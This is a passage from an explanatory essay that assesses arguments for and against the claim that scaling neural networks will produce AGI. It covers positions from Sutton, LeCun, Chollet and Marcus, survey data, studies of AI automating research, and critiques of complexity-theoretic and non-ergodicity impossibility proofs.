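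The goal can change a verdict just as much. A common argument for scaling is that larger models will predict the next word as well as people do, and that this would be enough for general intelligence because any question can be posed as text to continue. Skalse points out that GPT-3, GPT-2 and even GPT-1 already predicted the next word more accurately than people do. None of them was AGI, so an optimist has to name a level of prediction well above the human one and explain why it would be enough.

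### What the best-known positions assert

The essayist Gwern Branwen gave the optimistic view its usual name in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). On his strong version, once researchers have an architecture that scales well, they need only train ever larger networks on enough varied data. Sophisticated behaviour would then emerge because it is the easiest way for a network to do well on all of that data. This version implies that there is no in-principle limit, and it also assumes that the necessary budget is within reach. On the weak version, computation mainly helps people search for the right algorithms, which they must still invent piece by piece. Branwen's S is a large neural network of some scalable design, a much broader category than text predictors.

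People often cite Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in support of scaling. *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computation beat methods that build in human knowledge. He wrote that search and learning seem to scale without limit. The essay ranks methods but does not predict that any particular system will reach AGI. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton called language models the wrong route. He said they learn to imitate what people write, have no goal in the world, and cannot find out from experience whether they were right.

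This is not a contradiction, because Sutton regards internet text largely as stored human knowledge, and the supply is finite. He also allowed that a developer could in principle start with such knowledge and add learning from experience, but said that this had always turned out badly in practice. His argument against a pure text predictor therefore seems to describe an in-principle limit, since more imitation supplies no experience, while his argument against the systems that developers now build is a forecast about research based on history.

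Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, has called large language models an off-ramp on the highway to human-level AI. He argues that errors accumulate as a model generates text token by token, which would be an in-principle limit on that design. He also argues that text is an inadequate resource because it leaves out most of what a small child learns by watching and handling things, so more text would not supply it, though video might. His alternative is a deep network that learns to predict what happens next in an abstract summary of a scene and uses the predictions to plan. His objections therefore give no reason to think that neural networks in general will fail.

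François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, sets a different goal: in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, allowing for its built-in knowledge and experience. He considers skill alone weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce almost any single skill with enough training data. On his definition, adding data can make a model more skilful without making it more intelligent. This is an in-principle limit on what one resource can do for a model that stays fixed after training, and it is partly true by definition. In December 2024 Chollet accepted that OpenAI's o3 could adapt to tasks it had not met before, as its scores on his ARC puzzles suggested, but he did not call it AGI. Because o3 reasons at length before answering, it is a different kind of system from the one he had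 objected to.

Gary Marcus's position is the hardest to classify. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay for Nautilus, he wrote that the field might already be "approaching a point of diminishing returns", which describes a practical limit. He cited research in which larger models stopped improving on some measures of truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. But he also predicted that deep learning would be "only a tiny part" of what trustworthy AI needs. The main missing part, in his view, was the manipulation of symbols by rules, as in algebra or ordinary software. If no amount of scaling can replace that part, the limit is an in-principle one.

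Marcus offered examples and a mechanism for that stronger claim, but no proof. In a 2021 competition to play NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time, a purely symbolic program outscored the best deep learning entries by three to one. Marcus suspected that the networks did worse because they could not rely on similarity to situations they had seen. His explanation is reasonable, but the contest compared particular programs with particular resources. He also remarked that embeddings, the lists of numbers by which networks represent words, look a lot like symbols, which makes the distinction between what networks have and what he thinks they lack less clear.

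Marcus has since restated both halves. In November 2024 he wrote that language models had reached diminishing returns, again a practical claim. In July 2025 he argued that o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had vindicated him because they do better when they can run code, which manipulates symbols. That argument is about what S contains and implies no limit on a network that has such tools. His stated goal in 2022 was trustworthy AI, so a system could be generally capable and still fail his test by making occasional absurd mistakes.

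### Sorting Skalse's ten arguments

Skalse wrote his essay to make the case for doubting the scaling hypothesis better known, and did not think any of the ten arguments strongly refuted it. The claims in these arguments are quite different.

| What the argument asserts | Skalse's arguments |
|---|---|
| No limit, only caution | People have been bad at predicting AI; people overrate machines that use language |
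| No clear limit, but a missing premise | Ladders also scale until they don't; predicting words is not the same task as doing science or running a company |
| A practical limit | Early success may not extend to the full problem; "eventually" may require impossible amounts of data |
| An in-principle limit at first sight | Thought needs language-like structure; intelligence needs programs, and networks resemble circuits; networks memorize instead of understanding |
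| A problem not yet worked out | Networks that keep learning overwrite what they knew |

The argument from early success describes a practical limit, although Skalse words it more strongly. He writes that there is no way to get from 45% to 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled pictures, using decision trees. These classify by a series of simple tests. In his next argument, he lists decision trees among the methods that eventually reach any level of performance. Both statements can be true only if the first assumes just the pictures in CIFAR-10 and the second assumes an unlimited supply. His example of a chess-playing search method that cannot master Go also depends on limited computation, because Go has a finite number of positions and an unlimited search could cover them all.

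The argument about language-like structure comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Anyone who can think of a blue block on a red one can also think of a red block on a blue one, and people can have thoughts that nobody has had before, such as that there are no elephants on Jupiter. Fodor concluded that thoughts must be built from reusable parts, as sentences are. If networks cannot represent thoughts in this way, they should reach a limit somewhere. But when a reader objected, Skalse agreed that networks could in principle implement such structures and said he doubted only that they would learn them in a reasonable way. The disagreement is then about inductive bias and how much data the learning would take, and the limit may be only a practical one. He makes a similar concession about programs and circuits, noting that the attention mechanism in modern language models may get around the problem.

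Another reader objected that every argument from the sixth onward, except the one about word prediction, would also imply that people are not generally intelligent, because people forget things and their neurons do not obviously contain sentences. Skalse answered that a brain is not a blank slate trained by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters that networks use. He may be right, but his arguments then depend on this difference in training, and he admits that he does not know how the brain learns.

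Skalse treats forgetting as an open problem. He thinks a solution almost certainly exists and might not be complicated, but he expects it to require a new idea.

### What 76% of researchers doubted

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research. The Decoder reported in *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

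The survey had 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students. About 67% worked or studied mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, so probably only a small minority train the largest models. Respondents could also choose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body, so the 76% may be based on far fewer than 475 people.

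The question specifies few of the five terms. "Current AI approaches" in early 2025 could mean only text predictors, or it could include the then-new reasoning models. The phrase specifies no resource, amount or date, and The Decoder notes that AGI has no formal definition or agreed test. A respondent who thought the cost would be too high, one who thought success impossible, and one who expected AGI within five years through one new idea would all have given the same answer. The headline also omits the word "scaling", which turns doubt about one way of improving language models into doubt about the models themselves.

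Other answers suggest that many respondents had a missing ingredient in mind. Of those who took the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. But AAAI's panel did not regard human-level AI as impossible, and its chapter on AI with a physical body reports no intrinsic obstacles so far to agents that match or exceed human performance. The survey is good evidence that academic researchers in early 2025 expected to need more than scale, but it does not show which kind of limit they believed in.

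### Moving the terms after the result

Anyone can protect a claim from evidence by changing one of its terms after seeing the result. Critics can do this by narrowing the system, S. Suppose a critic says that deep learning will never multiply long numbers reliably. When a model succeeds by writing out the steps, the critic says he meant a model that answers at once. When another succeeds by running a short program, he says the program did the multiplication. Each reply may be accurate, but the claim was about deep learning in general and now covers only one way of using it.

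This charge applies only partly to Marcus. He recommended hybrids of networks and symbols long before o3, so he can fairly count a network with a code interpreter as a success for his position. It is much less clear that deep learning is a tiny part of such a system, since the network determines when to write a program, writes it and interprets the result.

A critic can also change G. In the comments on Skalse's essay, one reader reported that ChatGPT could multiply four-digit numbers by reasoning in words, while another had seen it get 1024 × 2047 wrong. Skalse replied that correct multiplication would not show the kind of generalization that AGI needs. This is consistent with the argument from Fodor, but Skalse did not name a task that would show such generalization, so readers cannot tell what success would count against his argument.

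Defenders do the opposite and widen "scaling" until it covers every new idea. Reinforcement learning on top of text prediction, long chains of reasoning and tool use were all new methods when developers introduced them. If a defender later calls them scaling, no breakthrough can count against the defender's position, because any breakthrough a critic demands will count as scaling once somebody enlarges it. One can avoid this by asking whether developers could have obtained the result by changing only the quantities in the earlier method.

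Skalse and another reader disagreed over such a case. OpenAI had made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 further on human feedback, and the reader argued that the improvement did not come from scale. Skalse classed InstructGPT with large transformers that have "some comparably minor things added on top". This wide definition is riskier for a critic, since it commits him to doubting more systems. The reader answered that such minor things had produced huge gains. Both descriptions are fair, because a change that takes little engineering can have a large effect, so critics have to define which systems they mean before the results are known.

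### Leaving the missing method to the machines

Scaling the present method could lead to general intelligence even if no budget would let the method itself produce it. Suppose an affordable budget makes the method good enough at AI research to discover a better one, which does produce general intelligence. The in-principle claim about the present method would still be true, yet developers who had only scaled it would end up with AGI. A critic who wants to exclude this indirect route must also show that scaled systems cannot find the better method.

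Finding a method for building AGI need not take every ability that AGI includes. A system might be excellent at testing training recipes and hopeless at many other things people do, and evolution produced brains without understanding anything. Still, inventing the method may require the ability that the system lacks. If it cannot cope with real novelty, it is a poor candidate to find a way past that limitation. Experiments are needed to find out whether present systems have enough of the relevant ability.

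In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested part of it. They gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed second model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt on each problem was the standard. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score and a model matches it in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

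Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. Multipliers at the frontier have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the final results, ignoring the computation used, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, so recent progress has mostly reduced the computation needed to find good results.

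These figures are strong evidence that current systems can direct at least some experiments, but weaker evidence that they could find a new paradigm. Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problems and a quick, reliable score, which researchers looking for a missing method would not have. When they withheld the score on four problems, the earlier Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

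Among 540 of the models' final submissions, some tuned a known recipe, others combined or modified published components, and none contained a newly invented one. A search through about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs found no inventions either. The human experts' submissions also contained no inventions, and 92% of them tuned or combined existing parts. A task limited to forty hours on one chip may be too small to require invention. If so, the test cannot distinguish people from machines on this point, and the models' results do not confirm the critic's view.

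Choosing a research problem appears to be harder for models than designing experiments. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models produced better study designs than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied the choice of ideas on a larger scale. Models read the literature in four areas of computing up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, which the study compared with papers people published in 2026. On ideas, the proposals overlapped with the human papers about 18% as much as the human papers overlapped with each other. The models often found the same problems as people but seldom the same concrete approaches, and sets of proposals up to 17 times larger did not close the gap.

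Scoring proposals by whether they match published work is conservative, because a method that everyone has missed would get no credit. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked experts to review proposals without knowing who had written them, and the proposals that matched no human paper did worst. However, the researchers tested small, cheap models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the result may understate what the strongest systems can do. They measured the shortfall at particular budgets, and nobody has shown that it would persist at every budget.

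## Checking a mathematical proof of impossibility

Most arguments against scaling rest on examples or a suspected mechanism, but a few critics offer a proof. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) use the Ingenia theorem to argue that nobody can feasibly build a human-like mind by machine learning. They conclude that learning human-like behaviour from data is NP-hard, which they explain as possible in principle but provably infeasible. This claim of intractability covers every learning method, present or future, whereas results on what a transformer (the architecture of current language models) can compute apply to one design.

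### What NP-hard means

Complexity theorists call a problem tractable if some program solves every case of it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, n. When n is 100, a program that takes n³ steps finishes in a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

Satisfiability, or SAT, is the standard example of a problem that seems to have no polynomial-time program. A case of SAT is a list of conditions on n statements, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The question is whether each statement can be set to true or false so that all the conditions are met. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, but checking any one combination is quick. SAT is therefore in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a short piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial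 time.

A reduction solves one problem by means of a program for another. For example, a machine that can square numbers can also multiply them, with a little adding and subtracting, because

ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4

Theorists prove a problem hard by reducing a known hard problem to it. For example, multiplication can be reduced to squaring, because 7 × 5 = (12² − 2²) / 4, where 12 is the sum of the two numbers and 2 is their difference. A fast squaring machine would therefore make multiplication fast, so if someone proved that multiplication is always slow, squaring would have to be slow too. The inference fails if the machine cannot accept every number that the reduction produces. A machine that squares only single digits cannot square 12, so it could be fast even if multiplication in general is slow.

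A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. The Cook-Levin theorem showed in the early 1970s that SAT is NP-hard. According to *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024), theorists soon found that many other problems they already believed intractable were also NP-hard, and so came to treat NP-hardness as sufficient reason to call a problem intractable. A fast program for any of these problems could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly. Most theorists believe that no such program exists, but nobody has proved this conjecture, which is known as P ≠ NP.

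### The idealised engineer

The theorem takes its name from Dr. Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who wants to train a program to behave like a person. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a source, D, which pairs situations with things people might do in them. Her data contain no errors or bias, and she can use any learning method at no cost.

Each situation s is a string of at most n binary digits, so n measures how complicated situations can get. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the smaller set of behaviours that a person might show in situation s. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

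Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that A does something human-like in a situation drawn from D. The fraction on the right is the chance level, the probability that a behaviour picked at random would be human-like. Her program A must beat chance by ε(n), and her method must produce such a program with probability at least δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) need only be non-negligible, meaning that for large n they are at least 1/n^d for some fixed d.

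The requirement on Dr. Ingenia's method is very weak. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, 10 of them are human-like in any given situation, and n is 1,000. Random choice succeeds 1% of the time. If d is 2, she needs a program that succeeds 1.0001% of the time, and her method has to find one in only one of every million attempts.

Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. They grant that human thought is a form of computation, so some program that meets the standard must exist, and that this program might run quickly. The only difficulty they claim is in finding it.

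### The puzzle behind the proof

The proof starts from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone has a source of examples, each consisting of a string of n binary digits and a label, 0 or 1. They also have a size limit k and a promise that one of two things is true:

- Some efficient program of size at most k predicts the label correctly every time.
- No program of size at most k, however slow, is correct with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^c), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

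The task is to decide which case holds. In the second case, the advantage over guessing is tiny, about 10⁻³⁰ if c is 1/2 and n is 10,000.

Perfect order can look like noise. Imagine 100 switches and a lamp that lights when an odd number of switches in some secret group are on. Given the group, a short program can predict the lamp perfectly. Yet any wrong guess at the group, even one that is wrong about a single switch, gives the right answer for exactly half of the possible settings, which is no better than chance. *The subset parity learning problem*, a post, explains that networks trained in the usual way, by gradual adjustment, cannot solve this puzzle in polynomial time because they get no sign that they are close. Algebra can solve it because each observation gives one equation about the secret group, and slightly more than 100 observations are normally enough to identify it.

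For Perfect-vs-Chance as a whole, no comparable trick is likely to exist. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is NP-hard.

Van Rooij and colleagues link the two problems by supposing that a polynomial-time method for AI-by-Learning exists and using it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. They treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set K equal to k. They run the method many times, test each program it produces on fresh examples, and keep the best. They answer that a perfect program exists if the best one does noticeably better than chance, and that none exists otherwise.

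This works in both cases. If a perfect program exists, the learning method must sometimes return one that beats chance. If it does so in 1% of runs, for instance, the probability that 500 runs all fail is below 1%. If no short program can beat chance, any program the method returns can only appear to do so by luck, and testing it on enough examples will show this. The procedure takes polynomial time, so a fast solution to AI-by-Learning would give a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance and to everything else in NP. AI-by-Learning therefore has no fast solution unless every problem in NP has one.

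### Flying pigs and decoys

The strength of van Rooij and colleagues' argument comes from how much they concede. Real engineers work with text scraped from the internet, stripped of context and full of errors, and they want a system far better than 1.0001%. If the task is infeasible even for Dr. Ingenia, the argument goes, it must be infeasible for real engineers. Building a mind in pieces would not help either, because an efficient way to build the pieces and join them would be an efficient way to build the whole.

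Many researchers hold that thinking is computation and infer that machines will soon think. Van Rooij and colleagues accept the premise but reject the inference, because a thing's being possible is not enough reason to expect it. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's 2005 reply to Steven Pinker: "Flying pigs are also possible in principle; possible in principle bakes no bread." They argue that anyone who calls AGI inevitable must have an efficient procedure that provably finds it.

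Fodor's remark is a fair answer to anyone who relies on possibility alone. But only people who claim certainty need a provably successful procedure. Drug companies search for treatments without that guarantee, and can still have good reasons to expect some searches to succeed. Refuting inevitability also falls well short of van Rooij and colleagues' conclusion that a human-like system within the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely".

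They anticipate the objection that current systems already seem rather human-like. They reply that any existing system came from either an efficient procedure or a slow one that was cut short, so by their theorem it cannot have solved the problem. They infer that it must make many errors, which people overlook because the tests are too easy. They cite a study by Schaeffer and colleagues that traced apparent jumps in ability to the researchers' choice of measure. They call existing systems "decoys" and argue that anyone who finds one very human-like has not tested it critically enough.

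Some tests of AI are too easy, but if every good result counts as evidence of a poor test, no result could count against the theorem's application to real systems. Van Rooij and colleagues also write that systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations, but that doesn't have to mean they will be wrong often. If each situation is described by 1,000 binary digits, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible situations. A system could fail in 2⁵⁰⁰ of them and, if all were equally likely, a user would almost certainly never see a failure. The formula for AI-by-Learning measures how often a program succeeds, not the number of situations in which it fails.

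### Two meanings of one letter

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traced the central problem to a change in what D means. Van Rooij and colleagues use D for the source of human behaviour when they describe Dr. Ingenia's task, but in the proof D can be any source whose examples a program can generate in polynomial time.

The proof depends on the wider meaning because it gives the learning method examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can come from any such source. A method that learned only from human behaviour might fail on them, just as the single-digit machine fails on 12. If it did, its existence would not provide a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and the contradiction would disappear. Van Rooij and colleagues have therefore proved only that it is intractable to learn from an arbitrary source that a short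 program fits. As Guerzhoy points out, computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn.

Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. People's chess moves follow the rules, their sentences mostly follow grammar, and the scenes they respond to have the regular structure of natural images. A learner can exploit these regularities. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour is hard to learn despite them, not that it is easy to learn.

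The objection also undermines the argument from concessions. Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a reliable lower bound on the difficulty of the real task because they removed so many real-world obstacles. But they also made the task harder in one respect, by requiring Dr. Ingenia's method to work on sources unlike anything human. Their version is therefore not necessarily easier than the real task, as a lower bound would require.

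The low bar set by van Rooij and colleagues also seems easy to clear if D really is human behaviour. Suppose one vague reply, such as "I'm not sure", would be human-like in 5% of situations. In the example with a chance level of 1%, a program that always gave this reply would clear the bar without learning anything else. A low bar makes an impossibility result stronger only if the task remains impossible. Van Rooij and colleagues could require much closer imitation, but they would then need a separate proof that human data make it infeasible.

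One possible defence is that D is not completely arbitrary in the proof, since examples must come from a reasonably fast process. Guerzhoy reports that both the paper and a social media post by van Rooij imply that this restriction matters. It ensures that the theorem covers sources of the same general kind as a brain, if thinking is computation. But it also allows sources that nobody has shown to resemble human behaviour, such as the output of a cryptographic hash function, which is designed to scramble its input beyond recovery. Human behaviour could therefore belong to this class and still be learnable, even though some sources in the class are not.

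Another defence is based on people's ability to carry out algorithms with pen and paper, including ones whose results are very hard to predict. Guerzhoy doubts that this makes human behaviour arbitrary. People mostly execute known algorithms, and a learner that sees the written steps, or a program for the same job, has a much easier task. Excluding the steps can make learning impossible for uninteresting reasons. For example, a learner cannot predict what a person will write when encoding a message with a secret random key, but neither can other people. Such cases would also have to make up almost all of human behaviour to keep a learner at chance level, and they are plainly a small part of it.

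Van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have published a detailed answer to Guerzhoy's objection. *Modern Alchemy* (Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, 2025) builds on the 2024 paper's criticism of "makeism", roughly the belief that researchers can rebuild the mind in a computer and would explain it by doing so. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article from the same group, again treats the intractability of human-level AI as proved and adds that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI. Neither the repeated claim nor the comparison with the sun's lifetime repairs the step that Guerzhoy questioned. His objection has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem.

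Guerzhoy is right that the theorem is a result about learning in general and that its application to human behaviour is a conjecture. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable, and that part of their paper still holds. Scaling may still fail for lack of data, money or ideas, but this proof does not add a reason to expect failure.

Other proofs could contain the same mistake. A reader can check for it by asking whether a proof concerns the worst case or the actual one, whether it would also rule out things known to be possible, such as human learning, and whether it ignores the built-in biases a learner brings to the data.

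### Worst cases and actual cases

If a problem is NP-hard, no program is likely to solve every case of it quickly, but some cases, or whole families of cases, can still be easy. Guerzhoy's example of an easy family is 2-SAT, the version of SAT in which each condition mentions only two statements.

In 2-SAT, a condition such as "A or B" means that if A is false, B must be true. A program can therefore guess a value for one statement and fill in every value that follows from it, without making another choice. If this produces no contradiction, the program keeps those values and never has to reconsider them. Otherwise it tries the opposite value, and if that also fails, the case has no solution. This procedure runs well within polynomial time. When a condition has three statements, such as "A or B or C", A being false means only that B or C is true, so the program has to choose again, and the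 possible sequences of choices multiply.

A particular SAT problem isn't necessarily hard just because SAT is NP-hard. It might be a case of 2-SAT, or have some other structure that makes it easier to solve. Engineers who check chip designs routinely solve very large SAT problems, which they can do because real designs produce highly structured problems.

Protein folding is an example closer to machine learning. Predicting how a chain of amino acids will fold is NP-hard in general, according to *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic*, yet DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the folds of many real proteins well. The post says this narrower task "is not hard, it's just big." Only a small and regular selection of the possible chains has survived evolution, and AlphaFold learned from known structures in that selection.

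Complexity theory has some practical relevance, although *10 quick takes about AGI* denies that it has practical implications for the limits of AI or human ability. Banks rely on encryption that seems hard to break for almost every key. This is average-case hardness, and a critic of scaling would need to show something like it for human behaviour. Hirahara and Nanashima have worked on the corresponding question for learning. They characterise the sources that can be learned efficiently in terms of how well a program can compress their output one item at a time, using each item to help predict the next. A proof about AGI would have to establish where human behaviour falls by such a standard.

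NP-hardness also describes only how the work grows as n increases, not how much is needed at any given n. An algorithm that takes 2^(n/100) steps is exponential, but it needs only about a thousand steps when n is 1,000. When n is 10,000, it needs about 10³⁰. Anyone who wants to conclude from NP-hardness that AGI is decades away, or further off than the death of the sun, has to say how large human situations are and calculate the number of steps at that size.

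### Proofs that prove too much

A quick way to test an impossibility proof is to replace its subject with something people already do. If the same reasoning would prove that impossible too, at least one step must be wrong.

Guerzhoy tested the proof of the Ingenia theorem by applying it to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The proof uses no fact about human behaviour except that examples of it are quick to generate. Replacing "human-like behaviour" with "correct labels for ImageNet pictures" throughout would therefore lead to the conclusion that learning to classify these pictures is intractable, but a neural network learned to classify them well in 2012.

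Guerzhoy's second example answers a possible objection to the ImageNet example, which is that intractability concerns growing problems, so success on a fixed collection with pictures of one size proves little. In the second example, a learner has to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale. However large the pictures are, the learner only needs to discover that it should take an average. The proof would make even this task intractable, so the error in the proof cannot be due to something peculiar to ImageNet.

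Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, uses phone autocorrect as a counterexample in the same way. Autocorrect would never finish if it had to consider every possible text, so it doesn't work like that. But Gyges wrongly treats the theorem as essentially a count of possibilities. He cites the paper's figure of some 10²⁷⁰ possible situations in a fifteen-minute conversation, but that number only illustrates how fast possibilities multiply. The proof itself works by reduction and involves no counting. The counterexample is still good because it tests the conclusion, regardless of how van Rooij and colleagues reached it.

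### Children and evolution

Children learn human-like behaviour from examples, so a proof that no method can do this in a feasible time would also apply to children, unless it includes a premise that distinguishes them from machines.

Children inherit a brain that evolution has shaped for the task, which may well explain why they succeed with so little data. But this does not support the Ingenia theorem, which is supposed to hold for any learning method, including one that starts with a suitable structure. None of the theorem's premises prevents an engineer from using such a method. Van Rooij and colleagues also cannot reply that brains do something no computer can, because they assumed that thinking is computation. Critics who reject this assumption need another argument, for instance that human behaviour is non-ergodic, meaning that it has no stable statistics for a learner to discover.

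One can then ask where the inherited structure came from. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, applies the argument to the origin of our species. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms that use language. He argues that if producing such organisms is computationally intractable assuming P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He thinks it would be easier to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe in such an accident.

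His dilemma leaves out the possibility that evolution succeeded through an enormous search, without luck and without contradicting P ≠ NP. Evolution had to produce only brains of the sizes that appeared, and it had billions of years and a whole planet of organisms to do so. Strictly speaking, the Ingenia theorem also does not apply to evolution, because there were no examples of human behaviour for it to learn from.

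Evolution does provide evidence against the broader claim, also in the 2024 paper, that no procedure can automate the creation of minds. An unguided process created them once, and whether engineers could carry out a comparable search depends on their resources.

### What a learner brings to the data

Any finite set of examples fits many rules, so a learner has to prefer some rules to others before it can predict anything new. This preference is called its inductive bias. The no-free-lunch theorems formalize this point, and people sometimes cite them as proof that general learning is impossible.

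If every possible way of labelling a set of inputs 0 or 1 counts equally, every learner has the same average accuracy as guessing on the inputs it has not seen. Suppose there are four inputs and a learner has seen the labels of three. Two complete labellings still fit, one with a 0 for the fourth input and one with a 1, and any prediction is right in only one of them. The same argument applies to each unseen input, however many inputs there are.

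But almost all possible labellings have no pattern. There are about a million possible inputs of 20 binary digits, and so around 2 to the power of a million labellings, nearly all of which look like records of coin tosses. Real-world problems are not drawn evenly from that collection. *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization* notes that the theorem concerns an average over all labellings, and that AGI would need to do well only on the kinds of problem that agents in the real world face. The theorem therefore shows that learning requires some inductive bias, but not that a suitable one is unavailable.

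Gyges likens the Ingenia theorem to the no-free-lunch theorems, and people do misapply both to AGI in similar ways. But the Ingenia theorem is the more demanding result. A no-free-lunch theorem includes all the patternless labellings, where no learner could succeed even with unlimited computation. Van Rooij and colleagues guarantee Dr. Ingenia that a short program fits her data, so there is always a pattern to find, and the only obstacle is that finding it may take too long.

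How long learning takes depends on the learner. In the puzzle of the lamp and the secret group of switches, a network that adjusts itself gradually makes no progress, but a learner built to look for equations of the right kind soon finds the answer. The network that succeeded on ImageNet was convolutional, meaning it looks for the same small patterns in every part of a picture, so what it learns about an ear in one corner helps it recognize an ear in another. That bias suits photographs, where objects can appear anywhere, but would be useless for data in which each position had its own unrelated meaning.

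Guerzhoy grants that nobody yet knows which biases would suit learning human behaviour as a whole, and that perhaps nobody ever will. But van Rooij and colleagues proved only that for every efficient learner there is some source it cannot learn, and the source can differ from one learner to the next. To rule out AGI through machine learning, they would have to prove that no efficient learner can learn one particular source, human behaviour, not even a learner whose biases suit it.

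## Checking the claim that minds cannot be modelled

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that some program would behave like a person, and dispute only whether anyone could find it in a feasible time. The entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith go further in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, arguing that AGI is mathematically impossible because nobody can adequately model the kind of system that produces intelligence. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) restates this argument and replies to critics who think that a computer can imitate a brain because a brain is physical.

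### Complex systems and missing models

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense. A complex system evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts and has no fixed set of possible states. They contrast it with a logic system, such as an engineered machine, whose behaviour equations can capture. Their argument has five steps:

1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system and has to deal with other complex systems.
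2. Complex systems are non-ergodic, a term from the mathematics of random processes.
3. Machine learning can guarantee good results only if the data a program meets in use come from the same distribution as its training data.
4. Non-ergodic processes break this condition, and scientists cannot write down the necessary equations by hand either.
5. A computer can only execute models, so without an adequate model no amount of computation will reproduce intelligence.

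The third step concerns how far a low average training loss can be trusted. With enough examples, the average loss on new data from the same source will probably be close to the training loss, but there is no such assurance for data from a different source. In *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous reviewer on Astral Codex Ten quotes the book's claim that complex systems generate data from a "constantly changing, evasive distribution".

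This argument does not depend on speed or hardware, so if it is sound, it sets an in-principle limit on every computer program, including the hybrids of neural networks and symbolic systems that Marcus recommends.

### A gamble with two averages

People sometimes use "non-ergodic" loosely for anything without stable statistics, but the mathematical meaning is narrower. A system is ergodic if it does not split into separate regions that its histories never leave. The mathematician George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that in such a system the average of a quantity X along one long history approaches its expected value, which is its average across all possible histories:

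(X₁ + X₂ + … + X_T)/T → E[X] as T grows

Dice behave this way. Rolling one die 6,000 times gives an average close to 3.5, and so does rolling 6,000 dice once.

Landgrebe and Smith use a gamble from Ole Peters, who studies ergodicity in economics, to show how the two averages can differ. In each round, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But if a player wins and loses equally often, their wealth shrinks by an average of roughly 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) is about 0.949.

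After two rounds, a player who starts with £100 is equally likely to have £225, £90, £90 or £36. These average £110.25, although three of the four outcomes are losses. After 100 rounds, the average fortune is about £13,000 and the typical one is about 52 pence. Only about 14% of players are ahead, but a few of them are so rich that they pull up the average.

This gamble is easy to model even though wealth in it is non-ergodic. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou (2018) look for a function of wealth whose changes are ergodic. For this gamble it is the logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition. Each round adds either 0.405 or −0.511 to the natural logarithm of wealth, an average of −0.053. Peters and Gell-Mann note in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) that the average change along a single history converges on that value with probability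 one. Someone who watched one player for a few hundred rounds could work out both multipliers and roughly how often each occurs, then use these to predict both the average and the typical fortune.

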